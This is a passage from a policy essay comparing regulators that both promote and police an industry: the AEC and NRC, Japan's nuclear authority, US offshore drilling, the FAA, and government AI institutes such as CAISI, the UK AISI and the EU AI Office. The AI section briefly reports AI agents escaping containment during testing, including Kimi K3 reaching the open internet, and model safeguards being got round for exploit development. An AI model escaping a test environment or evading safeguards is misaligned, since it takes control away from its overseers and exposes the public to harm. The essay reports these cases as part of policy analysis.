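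For these reactors, promotion and safety approval are back in one department. The department chose the projects, had to meet the president's deadline and approved the safety analyses. It has long judged the safety of its own reactors, but private companies are now using its authority to test designs they hope to sell.

The 1974 Act put new demonstration reactors under the NRC, but the difference between a commercial demonstration and an early test can be small. After Antares started its Mark-0 reactor, its chief executive wrote that "the goal of a reactor is to sell electricity to customers". He was describing the company's long-term plan, and a prototype can be an experiment and still serve a commercial purpose.

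The larger question is how much weight the NRC will give to the Energy Department's approval when a company later wants to sell power. Trump's order required a faster approval process for designs that the Energy or Defense Department had tested safely. David Wright, the NRC's chairman at the time, told senators that an Energy Department official said at a June 2025 meeting that the NRC would have to "rubber-stamp" the two departments' work. Wright said he had refused. Someone else familiar with the meeting told Camacho that the official had only proposed that the agencies review designs at the same time.

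NRC guidance issued in January 2026 lets its staff observe the departments' reviews, ask questions and comment on safety. In October the agency finalised a rule that lets companies use analyses and test data from those programmes in their licence applications, according to Newsroom America. Good data are useful regardless of who collects them, and the AEC's regulators had too few. But with 18 months to decide, the NRC might adopt a department's conclusions along with its measurements. Steve Burns, a former NRC chairman, called the guidance a "good thing" but said the real test would be how the NRC treats designs that the departments have already approved.

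### Accountability and speed

Supporters of presidential control argue that it is more democratic. Roberts wrote that when officials use power badly, the people should know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". He also argued that agencies protected from the president often end up under the influence of Congress. The AEC fits this pattern, since its commissioners spent much of their time trying to satisfy the Joint Committee.

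Elections are a poor check on rare accidents, though. A president can take credit for a new reactor within months, but a mistake in its design may not cause harm until several presidents later. Voters also need to see who made a decision, and the White House now reviews draft rules before they become public. Burns said this had "led to less transparency". One person familiar with the reviews told Camacho that the aim was "no daylight between the White House and the NRC". If the two always appear to agree, voters will struggle to tell which one to blame.

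The administration's other argument is that the NRC licenses reactors too slowly. In May 2025 the White House said that only two reactors had both begun construction and entered commercial operation since 1978, and blamed the NRC's "overly risk-averse culture". Ho Nieh, whom Trump made chairman in January 2026, defended the agency's autonomy that June but said that rising demand for power required faster licensing (Acharya 2026, *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*).

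On 9 November the NRC issued a construction permit for Long Mott, a four-reactor plant at a Dow chemical site in Texas. Simon August (2026) notes in *Reactor Permits Pile Up Under Trump* that the review met the 18-month schedule and that Long Mott was the third advanced reactor project the agency had cleared for construction that year. Dow has not yet decided to build it.

Reviews were getting faster before Trump's orders, and White House control has caused delays. The commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule on fusion reactors in May 2025, but it was still under White House review the following February. Judi Greenwald of the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which supports advanced reactors, complained that officials were adding "procedural hurdles" while giving experts and the public less time to comment.

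Critics worry most about safety. Allison Macfarlane, another former NRC chair, said that politicians and the industry were now influencing the regulator. Mathews argues that accidents are more likely than before the ruling unless companies, insurers and Congress do more to prevent them. An increase in risk seems plausible, but he doesn't estimate its size, and the NRC's worst failures, at Three Mile Island and Davis-Besse, happened while its commissioners were protected from removal.

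Losing that protection would matter most for a costly order like the one that closed five plants in March 1979. Commissioners who could lose their jobs for such an order might still give it, but they would have more reason to avoid it. The public might never hear of an order the NRC decided not to give.

### What still binds the NRC

The president can replace the commissioners, but he cannot change the law they apply. Before they license a plant, they still need "reasonable assurance" that the public will be adequately protected, and opponents can sue if they think the NRC has ignored that requirement. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, judges no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, so a president has less freedom to change what the nuclear laws mean by having the NRC reinterpret them.

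*Loper Bright* gives judges more power over the meaning of statutes than over engineering. In the Detroit and emergency cooling cases, judges left safety questions to the agency. They also usually act only after the agency has decided.

Insurers can act sooner. The Price-Anderson Act requires companies to buy private liability insurance, and Mathews expects premiums to rise substantially for those that cannot show they have analysed their risks carefully. But the Act also caps what insurers have to pay, so they have less reason than people living near a plant to worry about the largest accidents.

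Congress has more power than either. Democrats won control of it in November 2026 and in January will take over the committees that oversee the NRC. In a September letter from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), senators had already asked Nieh to justify changes to 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents, and asked for the formal objections that NRC staff had filed. Congress can hold hearings and cut the agency's funding or attach conditions to it, and the Senate can reject the president's nominees. But both parties want more nuclear power, so neither is likely to use these powers just to slow licensing.

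The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could also require more than a bare majority of commissioners to approve a decision. If the NRC needed four of five votes, three Republicans could not license a reactor without a Democrat. The president could still fire both Democrats, but the remaining three commissioners could not license anything until the Senate confirmed another commissioner. The rule would also let two commissioners block a safe reactor or a necessary safety rule. To pass it, Congress would need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

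## Have other separations of promoter and regulator worked?

Japan offers the best evidence that separating a regulator from a promoter can work. In 2012 it moved nuclear safety out of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and the new regulator has since kept reactors shut against their owners' wishes. Two American industries offer weaker evidence. The Interior Department split its offshore drilling agency in 2010–11 and rejoined most of it in 2026, and nobody has shown that drilling was safer while the agency was split. Flying has become much safer since 1996, though Congress did not split the aviation agency.

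### What the nuclear treaty requires

Most countries that run nuclear plants have promised to keep promotion and regulation apart by joining the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which governments adopted in 1994, eight years after the Chernobyl disaster. Article 8 requires each member to give its regulator enough authority, expertise, money and staff, and to take "appropriate steps to ensure an effective separation" between the regulator's functions and those of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy (text reproduced by the Red Cross federation, IFRC 2020).

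A government can satisfy that wording without creating a separate agency, because it has to separate only the functions and decides for itself which steps are appropriate. The AEC, whose regulators had their own building, might have claimed to comply. The preamble to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* leaves responsibility for safety with the state that has jurisdiction over the plant. Members review each other's reports every three years, but they cannot penalise a country that falls short.

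### Japan before Fukushima

Japan set up its Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) in 2001, during a broad government reorganisation. NISA belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. The agency was supposedly independent of the ministry's energy branch, but The Japan Times' *Time to give nuke watchdog teeth* (2011) described the ministry's influence as strong.

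In June 2007 ten experts from nine countries, mostly senior regulators, spent six days reviewing NISA for the IAEA. The IAEA's standard required a regulator to be "effectively independent" of promoters, so that it could act without pressure from interests that might conflict with safety. The reviewers concluded that NISA met the standard, according to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007). They noted that one minister was responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power, but that the law required him to put safety first if safety conflicted with promotion. They suggested only that Japan might make NISA's independence clearer in its legislation.

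This was a generous reading, though the reviewers had limited means to test it. They came at Japan's invitation and worked partly from NISA's self-assessment, and the IAEA describes such reviews as neither inspections nor audits. They did notice that NISA paid too little attention to human error and management, and that its duties overlapped with those of the Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate body that double-checked its licensing reviews.

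In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament appointed an independent inquiry under Kiyoshi Kurokawa. In July 2012 its members called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power. They found that the company and the nuclear regulator, NISA, had both known since 2006 that a tsunami high enough to reach the site could cut off all its electricity, but NISA had not made the company do anything about it.

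The inquiry's verdict was harsher than some others. *Lessons From Fukushima* compared four investigations of the disaster and found that they interpreted it differently and criticised those responsible to different degrees. Brookings' *Preventing nuclear meltdown* attributes much of NISA's failure to not keeping up with new science and not enforcing its rules strictly. An independent regulator can make both mistakes, but NISA's officials also moved between regulatory and promotional posts in the same ministry, so an official who made trouble for a utility might later have to work with it.

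### What changed in 2012

Japan replaced NISA in September 2012 with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, a commission of five experts attached to the Environment Ministry. Parliament must approve its members, and the law restricts staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. In 2014 the authority absorbed the technical organisation that had done many of NISA's inspections. Within two years it therefore had both legal independence and its own experts, a combination the NRC never fully achieved because it depended on another agency's laboratories.

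The authority's decisions suggest the change was real. It gave utilities five years to build backup control facilities that could survive a terrorist attack, and refused to extend the deadline when they fell behind. Kyushu Electric had to shut a reactor at its Sendai plant in March 2020 because it had not finished the work. In 2024 the authority refused to let Tsuruga 2 restart because it could not rule out an active fault under the reactor. By then the government wanted more reactors running, so public anger after the accident no longer fully explains the authority's strictness.

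In *Japan's Nuclear Disaster and the Politics of Safety Governance*, Koppenborg concludes that the Nuclear Regulation Authority resisted capture by the industry and raised the cost of nuclear power. A conference paper, *Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority*, calls its independence unexpected because nuclear regulators tend to be less independent than regulators in other fields. Japan's case is therefore weak evidence of how such separations usually turn out.

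The authority's strictness has critics too. George Apostolakis, a former NRC commissioner quoted by the International House of Japan (2026), said of the authority, "they're really killing the industry." Of the 54 reactors Japan had before the accident, only 14 had restarted by the end of 2024. Courts and local governments had held up some of the others, so the authority was not solely responsible for the delays. The case is evidence that a separate regulator can refuse approval, but it doesn't show that the refusals were justified.

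Some old faults survived the reform. World Nuclear News' *IAEA praises reform of Japan's nuclear regulator* reported that an IAEA team praised the authority's independence and openness in 2016. But the team found the inspection rules too rigid for inspectors to react quickly to what they saw. Claims Journal's *More Room for Improvement in Japan Nuclear Safety* (2016) reported that a Japanese regulator admitted the IAEA had raised the same issue in 2007 and Japan had done nothing. Parliament changed the law in 2017.

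The authority has also begun to relax its rules. In April 2026 it approved a plan to count the five-year deadline for antiterrorism facilities from when a reactor begins operating, instead of from when the authority approves the construction plan, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Eases Rule on N-Plant Antiterror Facility Deadline* (2026). Reactors can now run for up to five years without protection that the authority once thought important enough to close Sendai over, though the old deadline may have been unrealistic.

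### Offshore drilling, split and rejoined

The Minerals Management Service, which the Interior Department created in 1982, leased seabed in American waters to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue, and enforced safety rules on the rigs. The leases were among the federal government's largest sources of income apart from taxes. AllGov's *Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (Minerals Management Service)* recounts that both political parties criticised the service for uncollected royalties and "ethical lapses".

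On 20 April 2010 BP's Macondo well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon rig, killing 11 workers and causing the largest marine oil spill in American history. The next month the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, ordered the breakup of the Minerals Management Service. By October 2011 the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management handled leasing, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement handled safety, and a third office collected the revenue.

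President Obama's commission on the spill reported in January 2011. It traced the blowout to a series of mistakes by BP and its contractors, Halliburton and Transocean, but also found that the pursuit of revenue had weakened oversight for years and that the service's staff lacked the training and experience to judge deepwater drilling. It recommended an independent safety agency within the Interior Department, led by a technical expert with a fixed term. NRDC's *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*, a statement by an environmental group, credits the commission with the split, but Salazar had ordered it eight months before the commission reported. His version was weaker than the commission's because the safety director had no fixed term and answered to the same assistant secretary as the head of leasing, just as the AEC's regulators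 and promoters had answered to the same commissioners.

GAO auditors found problems with the safety work after the separation. In 2016 they reported that the new bureau was still investigating accidents under policies from before the Deepwater Horizon disaster. In November 2026, in *Offshore Oil and Gas*, they again called on the department to do more to ensure the country is prepared for oil spills.

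No comparable spill has occurred in American waters since 2010, but this is weak evidence about the split's effect. The old service went 28 years before its one spill on that scale. If such spills happened on average once every 28 years with or without the split, the chance of 15 years without one would be e^(−15/28), or nearly 60 per cent.

On 10 July 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum merged leasing and safety into a new Marine Minerals Administration. He kept revenue collection separate, so he accepted one of critics' two concerns about conflicts of interest in the old service. He dismissed the other, about combining leasing with safety, in his order, the Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*. He argued that reviews had blamed the disaster mainly on "operational failures by companies", not on how the service was organised.

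That is true of the well itself, but a safety agency exists to catch companies' failures, so it does not settle whether the agency did its job. The better argument for the merger is that the two bureaus shared offices in several cities but paid for separate managers and computer systems, while overseeing nearly 1,300 offshore structures and carrying out about 12,000 inspections a year. Jim Noe, an energy lawyer quoted in Holland & Knight's *Shrunken Offshore Energy Regulator Faces an Outsize Challenge* (2026), said people had discussed reuniting the bureaus since the split, and that the oil industry was not behind the move.

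Burgum kept the safety rules and ordered the new agency to expand its inspections. But he wrote that the merger would help advance the administration's "energy dominance and critical minerals priorities", which gives the safety regulator a promotional purpose. Six days later the agency released a proposed notice for a sale of seabed mineral leases (Schuler 2026, *Trump Administration Advances First Offshore Critical Minerals Lease Sale*). The loss of inspectors may matter more than the merger. Both bureaus had already lost scores of staff (Northey and Stevenson 2026, *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge*), and the administration wanted further budget cuts.

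*Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that former investigators have warned the merger could weaken oversight. Senior Democrats had asked GAO to examine the plan two days before Burgum signed the order (*Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, Jared Huffman's office, 2026). They could do little else, because one secretary had split the agency by order and another could rejoin it the same way, whereas undoing the AEC's split would take an act of Congress.

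### Aviation changes its wording

From 1958 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was legally required to promote civil aviation and keep it safe. In May 1996 ValuJet Flight 592 caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. Lunken recounts in *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?* that critics accused the FAA of letting the airline cut costs at the expense of safety. Transportation Secretary Federico Peña asked Congress to give the agency a single primary mission, "safety and only safety".

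The law that Congress passed that October has a section titled "Elimination of dual mandate", but it did not fully eliminate the dual mandate. Congress made safety and security the highest priorities in air commerce and deleted "promoting" from the phrase "promoting, encouraging, and developing civil aeronautics", but kept "encouraging" and "developing". The House had also wanted to remove promotional language from another part of the law, but the final version followed the Senate, which only added safety to that part.

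A senator who had worked on the change told colleagues that it would let the FAA focus "solely and deliberately" on safety, according to the Congressional Record. But the negotiators who wrote the final text said they did not want "any changes in the FAA's current organization or functions" and were responding to "any public perceptions that might exist" of a conflict.

American airlines had no major fatal passenger crashes between February 2009 and January 2025. A few words in a statute cannot explain that record, but the record does show that an industry can become very safe under an undivided regulator. Airlines make millions of flights a year, so weaknesses show up much sooner than in reactors or deepwater wells. Crashes are also investigated by a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, which Congress made fully independent in 1975, the year the NRC opened. The board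 can publicly criticise the FAA but cannot give it orders. After a cargo fire in 1988, it asked for fire detectors and extinguishers in holds like the one on Flight 592. The FAA refused because of the cost and did not require them until 1998.

The 737 MAX showed the limits of the 1996 change. One of these Boeing airliners crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in all, after faulty readings from a sensor caused software to push the planes' noses down. The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the plane. In 2020 Democratic staff on the House transportation committee reported that FAA managers had sometimes overruled the agency's engineers at Boeing's request. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that about 15 more could follow over the fleet's lifetime if the problem wasn't fixed, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked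 on the software.

The remaining duty to encourage aviation may have contributed to this, but dependence on the manufacturer explains it more directly. A separate regulator with too few engineers would also have had to rely on Boeing's.

### Comparing the cases

| Regulator | Legally separate from the promoter? | Own experts? | Own money? | Power to stop an activity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's NISA, 2001–2012 | No | Some, plus an outside technical body | Part of the ministry's budget | Yes, in the minister's name |
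| Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority, since 2012 | Yes, by law | Yes | Own budget, within the Environment Ministry's | Yes |
| Minerals Management Service, 1982–2010 | No | Too few | Shared with leasing | Yes |
| Offshore safety bureau, 2011–2026 | Partly, by the secretary's order | Yes | Own budget and inspection fees | Yes |
| Marine Minerals Administration, since July 2026 | No | Shared with leasing | Shared with leasing | Yes |
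| FAA, since 1996 | No | Yes, but manufacturers' employees do much of the certifying | Mostly taxes on aviation | Yes |

All six regulators had the legal power to stop a dangerous activity, so that power does not explain why they behaved so differently. Japan's new authority is the only one that clearly has both legal separation and experts, and it has the strongest record of refusing what its industry wanted. One case cannot show which of the two mattered more, or whether the authority needed both. Japan also rewrote its safety standards when it created the authority, which may explain part of that record.

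A more serious problem is that people study these cases because of disasters. Agencies that combined the two jobs and avoided disaster rarely attract an inquiry, so every combined agency in the sample looks bad. Until 2006, France's nuclear regulators answered to government ministers, including the industry minister, and the country ran dozens of reactors without a catastrophe. Reforms that follow a rare disaster also look more effective than they are, since the next decade will probably be quieter whatever the government does. And separate regulators fail too, as the NRC did at Davis-Besse.

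Comparing how regulators with different loyalties decided the same question would be more informative, and the second 737 MAX crash nearly allows this. Within three days, China, the European Union and many other governments had grounded the plane, while the FAA, in Boeing's home country, still said it had no basis for doing so. The FAA grounded the plane on 13 March 2019, citing new satellite data and evidence from the wreckage. The comparison is imperfect because Europe is home to Boeing's main rival, Airbus, and countries that do not build airliners had less to lose by acting early.

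## Do government AI institutes face the same conflict?

Most government AI institutes face a milder conflict than the AEC did, because they test models and give advice but cannot license or ban anything. Political control of their findings is a bigger problem, at least in the United States, where Trump administration officials told the American institute in June 2026 to stop publishing its reports. The European Union's AI Office is structured more like the AEC, because it can help force a company to withdraw a model and belongs to a department that also promotes European AI.

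### Three institutes with mixed aims

The Biden administration put its AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement laboratory in the Commerce Department. The institute had two aims from the start, and its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, spoke of "promoting safe AI innovation" in CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety*. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it openly commercial tasks. It was to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and secure "US dominance" in setting international AI standards, according to Tech Policy Press' *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable Tech Innovators*. By November 2026 the government had renamed it again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence,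 but most writing about it uses the name CAISI.

The British government opened its institute in November 2023, within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the change would help "unleash AI and grow the economy". But he narrowed the institute's work to serious risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and did not ask it to represent British companies. Kyle justified the institute by its contribution to growth, whereas CAISI itself has promotional duties.

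The European Commission set up its AI Office in 2024 to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Since August 2026 the Act has let the Commission demand documents, test a model itself, fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, and order it to restrict or withdraw the model. The office also has a promotional side, and the Commission's 2024 description of its structure listed a unit for AI innovation alongside the units for regulation and safety.

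| | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | Commerce Department, through NIST | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | European Commission |
| Promotional duties | Helps American companies and opposes foreign rules | None of its own | Supports European AI development |
| Money per year | About $15 million | About $80–90 million | Part of the Commission's budget |
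| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Legal right |
| Can it stop a model? | No | No | Yes, through the Commission |

Published figures for CAISI's budget differ. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) puts it at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* adds half of a two-year $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, for a 2026 total of $15 million, just over a sixth of the British figure.

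### Unpublished results

In 1965 the AEC's commissioners decided how much the public would learn about the worst possible reactor accident. CAISI's director has less control over what the public learns than they did, because officials elsewhere in the government can stop CAISI's reports.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their release. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's notice, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. CAISI deleted the notice a few days later. Gold, a CNN reporter, wrote that the White House had asked for the deletion, saying that the notice would conflict with an executive order.

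On 2 June, Trump signed an order on AI security that told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests of what advanced models can do in cyberattacks. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers, according to *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), from Senator Ted Budd's office. A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's story, names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials. The pause followed growing concern that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons.

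This was a better reason for secrecy than the AEC had. A detailed report on how a model finds software flaws could help an attacker, but nobody could have used Brookhaven's figure of 45,000 deaths to cause a meltdown.

Keeping the testing rules secret is harder to justify. The White House finished a voluntary testing framework in August, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the framework had still not been released. The administration later declined to give key documents about it to the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The AEC at least published its interim cooling criteria, so critics could point out that they were vague. Outsiders have not been able to check whether the AI framework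 has similar weaknesses.

CAISI has not stopped publishing entirely. In July 2026, it and AISI published a preliminary assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. They found that the model's "safeguards did not prevent it from attempting cyber exploit development", according to a letter to the commerce secretary from Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China. But Khanna complained that CAISI had stopped reporting on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although under Trump's AI Action Plan it was supposed to study them and publish "as appropriate".

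NIST's list of CAISI's earlier publications includes an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, another Chinese company. It also includes a test that the American and British institutes ran together before a model's release, when both still had "safety" in their names.

A critical report on a Chinese model serves both of CAISI's aims, because it warns users and makes American products look better, while one on an American model may help safety but hurt competitiveness. CAISI also has an innocent reason to publish less about American models, since it tests some of them before the companies release them. Its record therefore doesn't prove that it has protected American companies, but people outside the government would struggle to find out if it had done so.

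The nuclear industry's trade association wanted the 1965 estimate kept quiet, but OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI shortly before the Journal's report. Senator Budd, a Republican, asked the administration to let CAISI publish again, arguing that its research helps American developers compete. An agency with a duty to promote an industry can therefore have a reason to publish findings when it expects them to make the industry look good or help it improve.

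Britain's AISI seems to have more freedom than the American CAISI. Transformer reports that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. Those documents are an imperfect record of either institute's work because the companies wrote them.

In the summer of 2026, AISI also disclosed a serious failure of its own to contain AI agents (programs that carry out tasks independently), as did OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta (LawAI, 2026). But AISI belongs to a ministry, so a minister could give it the same order that CAISI received.

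### Too little money, but no rival programme

Milton Shaw could put breeder reactors ahead of light-water safety research because he controlled the money for both. No official in Washington has a comparable job in AI. Private companies pay to develop the largest models, and their managers make most of the decisions about how much to spend on making the models more capable and how much on checking that they are safe. Congress and the public have more trouble examining those decisions than ones made inside the government.

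CAISI is still short of money. Its $15 million has to cover tests for at least five American developers, research on standards, and evaluations of foreign models. The AEC's regulators had about $80 million in 1969 and about $360 million in 1974, in today's dollars, though CAISI needs less because it doesn't license anything.

A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million and set out its duties in law for the first time. According to Transformer, lawmakers tried to get closer to the $100 million in a draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, but a House rule barred them from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee.

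The June order may also have spread the government's testing money and staff more thinly. Some officials told the Journal that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

### Testing by permission

The AEC's regulators relied on companies for much of their information, but they could deny a permit to a company that refused to answer their questions. CAISI cannot do this because it does not issue permits. The AI Now Institute, a research group that favours stricter regulation of technology companies, compares AI with medicines. The Food and Drug Administration has power over drug companies because they cannot sell a new drug without its approval, and AI developers face no similar barrier.

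CAISI is better placed than the AEC was in one respect, because it can test the actual product. Developers often give it a version with some or all of the safeguards removed. The AEC's engineers could not break a pipe in a commercial reactor to see what happened, so they relied on a model with a nine-inch core. Testing the actual product also has risks. According to Khanna, Kimi K3 escaped from a testing environment in August 2026 and reached the open internet.

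However, CAISI can examine only what companies agree to show it. If a company disliked CAISI's findings, it could offer less access next time. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but CAISI's testers have a reason to stay on good terms with developers. The EU's AI Office depends less on goodwill because it can demand access by law, though it still needs staff who can understand what they receive.

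Such staff are hard to find outside the companies. In the 1950s most people who understood reactors worked for the AEC or its contractors, and today many who understand the largest AI models work for the firms that build them. CAISI has recruited some of them, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who used to lead research at OpenAI on making models do what people want.

Hiring from the industry can also cause political trouble. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer reports that people attributed this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had worked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. In November CAISI still had no permanent director, and two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked its staff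 to report informally to a White House office. The law protected the NRC's commissioners from dismissal until June 2026, but the White House could remove Burns without showing cause.

### The models that Commerce blocked

The AEC's commissioners hurried some decisions because the country wanted reactors. By contrast, the first big American decision about releasing an AI model was to restrict access. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, the department used its export-control powers, apparently after another company warned that foreign adversaries could get around the models' limits on finding software flaws. Amrith Ramkumar, a Wall Street Journal reporter interviewed in PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*,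 said it was the first known case of the government telling a leading AI company that its models were unsafe for the public and had to be shut off.

The department stopped one of the country's most advanced products even though its mission is economic growth. CAISI's tests seem to have had little to do with the decision. CAISI apparently tested the model a few days earlier, and officials reportedly briefed Fall on what it could do. Transformer attributes the outcome to a "war of influence" among presidential advisers and business leaders. The treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff later pressed the department to work with Anthropic to restore access. The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it, again with little involvement from CAISI.

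When the AEC approved the Detroit reactor, the trade unions could at least demand a hearing, read the decision and challenge it in the Supreme Court. Ramkumar said few specifics were known about the order to Anthropic. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell whether officials acted mainly because of the danger, because a competitor had complained, or because they disliked the company.

The government has also shortened the time it wants for testing. An early draft of the June order reportedly asked companies to share their models 90 days before release. The final version asks for up to 30 days, and companies can decline. The AEC came under similar pressure in 1965 to halve the time it took to grant a construction permit. Thirty days may be enough to test for some dangers but not others.

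### Europe's closer match

The AI Office is more likely than CAISI to have a conflict like the AEC's. Some of its staff enforce the law on AI developers while others try to help European AI grow, and both groups answer to the European Commission. The Commission might have to decide whether to order a promising European company to withdraw a model, much as the AEC's commissioners had to decide whether to license reactors they wanted to see built.

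The EU's AI Office differs from the AEC in two ways, however. Developers can release models without the European Commission's permission, so the office has no queue of applications to clear. The most advanced models also come from the United States and China, so strict enforcement would fall mostly on foreign companies. Europe similarly found it easier than the United States to ground the Boeing 737 MAX, an American plane. The office's treatment of a European developer would reveal more about its independence, but it has had its full powers only since August 2026.

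Strict enforcement might also bring the office into conflict with CAISI, the American safety institute, which has a duty to resist foreign rules it considers burdensome. CAISI could then have to argue against a European safety rule on behalf of the companies whose models it tests.

### Would a new home help?

Some members of Congress have considered moving CAISI out of the Commerce Department, because that department's mission to promote economic growth could conflict with CAISI's work on safety. People made much the same argument for splitting the AEC. The members have discussed moving CAISI to the Energy Department, which has experience of national security work and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. But the Energy Department both chose and approved private companies' test reactors in 2025–26 while working to a presidential deadline, so CAISI might face a similar conflict there.

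Obernolte and Trahan's draft bill would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. It would license private organisations to audit AI models. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations.

Others want the government to approve models before release. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) treats the rules of the NRC, the aviation agency and the drug agency as tested templates for licensing AI. It also notes that an agency would need authority from Congress, and that a ban on publishing research or releasing a model could count as prior restraint, in which the government forbids speech in advance. American courts rarely allow prior restraint.

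The idea has some support on the political right. More than 60 of Trump's allies in a group called Humans First, backed by his former adviser Steve Bannon, asked him to require government approval for the most advanced models, according to a passage quoted in The Glittering Eye's *Who Should Regulate What?*.

A smaller reform would leave CAISI where it is and change who checks the government's work. One of the projects in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) would add independent assessment and published criteria to the June order. This would address the secrecy more directly than moving CAISI would, since a new department could also tell CAISI not to publish.

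### The case for combining the jobs

The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025) presents the AEC as a model to copy. Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic, who study competition with China, want clear, centralised federal rules that encourage commercial AI. They credit the 1954 Atomic Energy Act and its single federal regulator with helping America lead in nuclear technology "safely and securely". The AEC did help create an industry, but the safety disputes of its last years damaged confidence in it, and by 1974 the agency supported its own abolition.

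The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) may be a better example of a dual mandate that works. It helps countries use nuclear technology and inspects them to check that they are not making weapons. This help gives governments a reason to accept inspections. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) reports that most assessments find the agency "remarkably successful" at promoting nuclear energy, building agreement on safeguards and monitoring for violations. The paper proposes a similar international body for AI, alongside national regulators.

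Law and Ho (2023), in *Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance of AI?*, also consider what AI policy can learn from the IAEA. Two of the studies they cite suggest that combining the two jobs has a drawback. Matthew Fuhrmann (2009) and Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow (2014) found that countries that received help with peaceful nuclear technology were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

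CAISI has less to offer AI companies than the IAEA offers governments. The companies can build models without its help, although they may value expert testing and a sympathetic contact in Washington. The British institute also gets early access to leading American models, but it has no duty to promote the companies that make them. Those companies may cooperate because the institute cannot punish them. If so, a testing institute can get access without promoting companies, but it might lose some of that access if it became a regulator.

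Some people argue that closer ties to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and money. Britain's experience gives this argument some support. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute appears to have more influence over other agencies than CAISI does. But being close to political leaders helps a safety institute only while those leaders want to hear its findings.

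Just Security (2025) warns that one large AI disaster could destroy public trust, as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did for nuclear power, so anyone who wants the industry to succeed should want it to be safe. AEC officials would have recognised this argument. It is probably true in the long run, but AI companies are racing to release better models every few months and are under even more pressure for quick results than the AEC was.

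### The NRC as a warning

Several writers cite the same history as a reason not to create a nuclear-style regulator for AI. The Spectator Australia's *How should AI be regulated?* (2025) argues that a Department of Electricity set up in 1900 would have had to write rules for houses, toys, toasters and aeroplanes. Governments regulated each use of electricity separately, and the article recommends doing the same with AI. It also reports that many energy analysts blame the concentration of authority in the AEC and then the NRC for slowing the licensing of nuclear plants.

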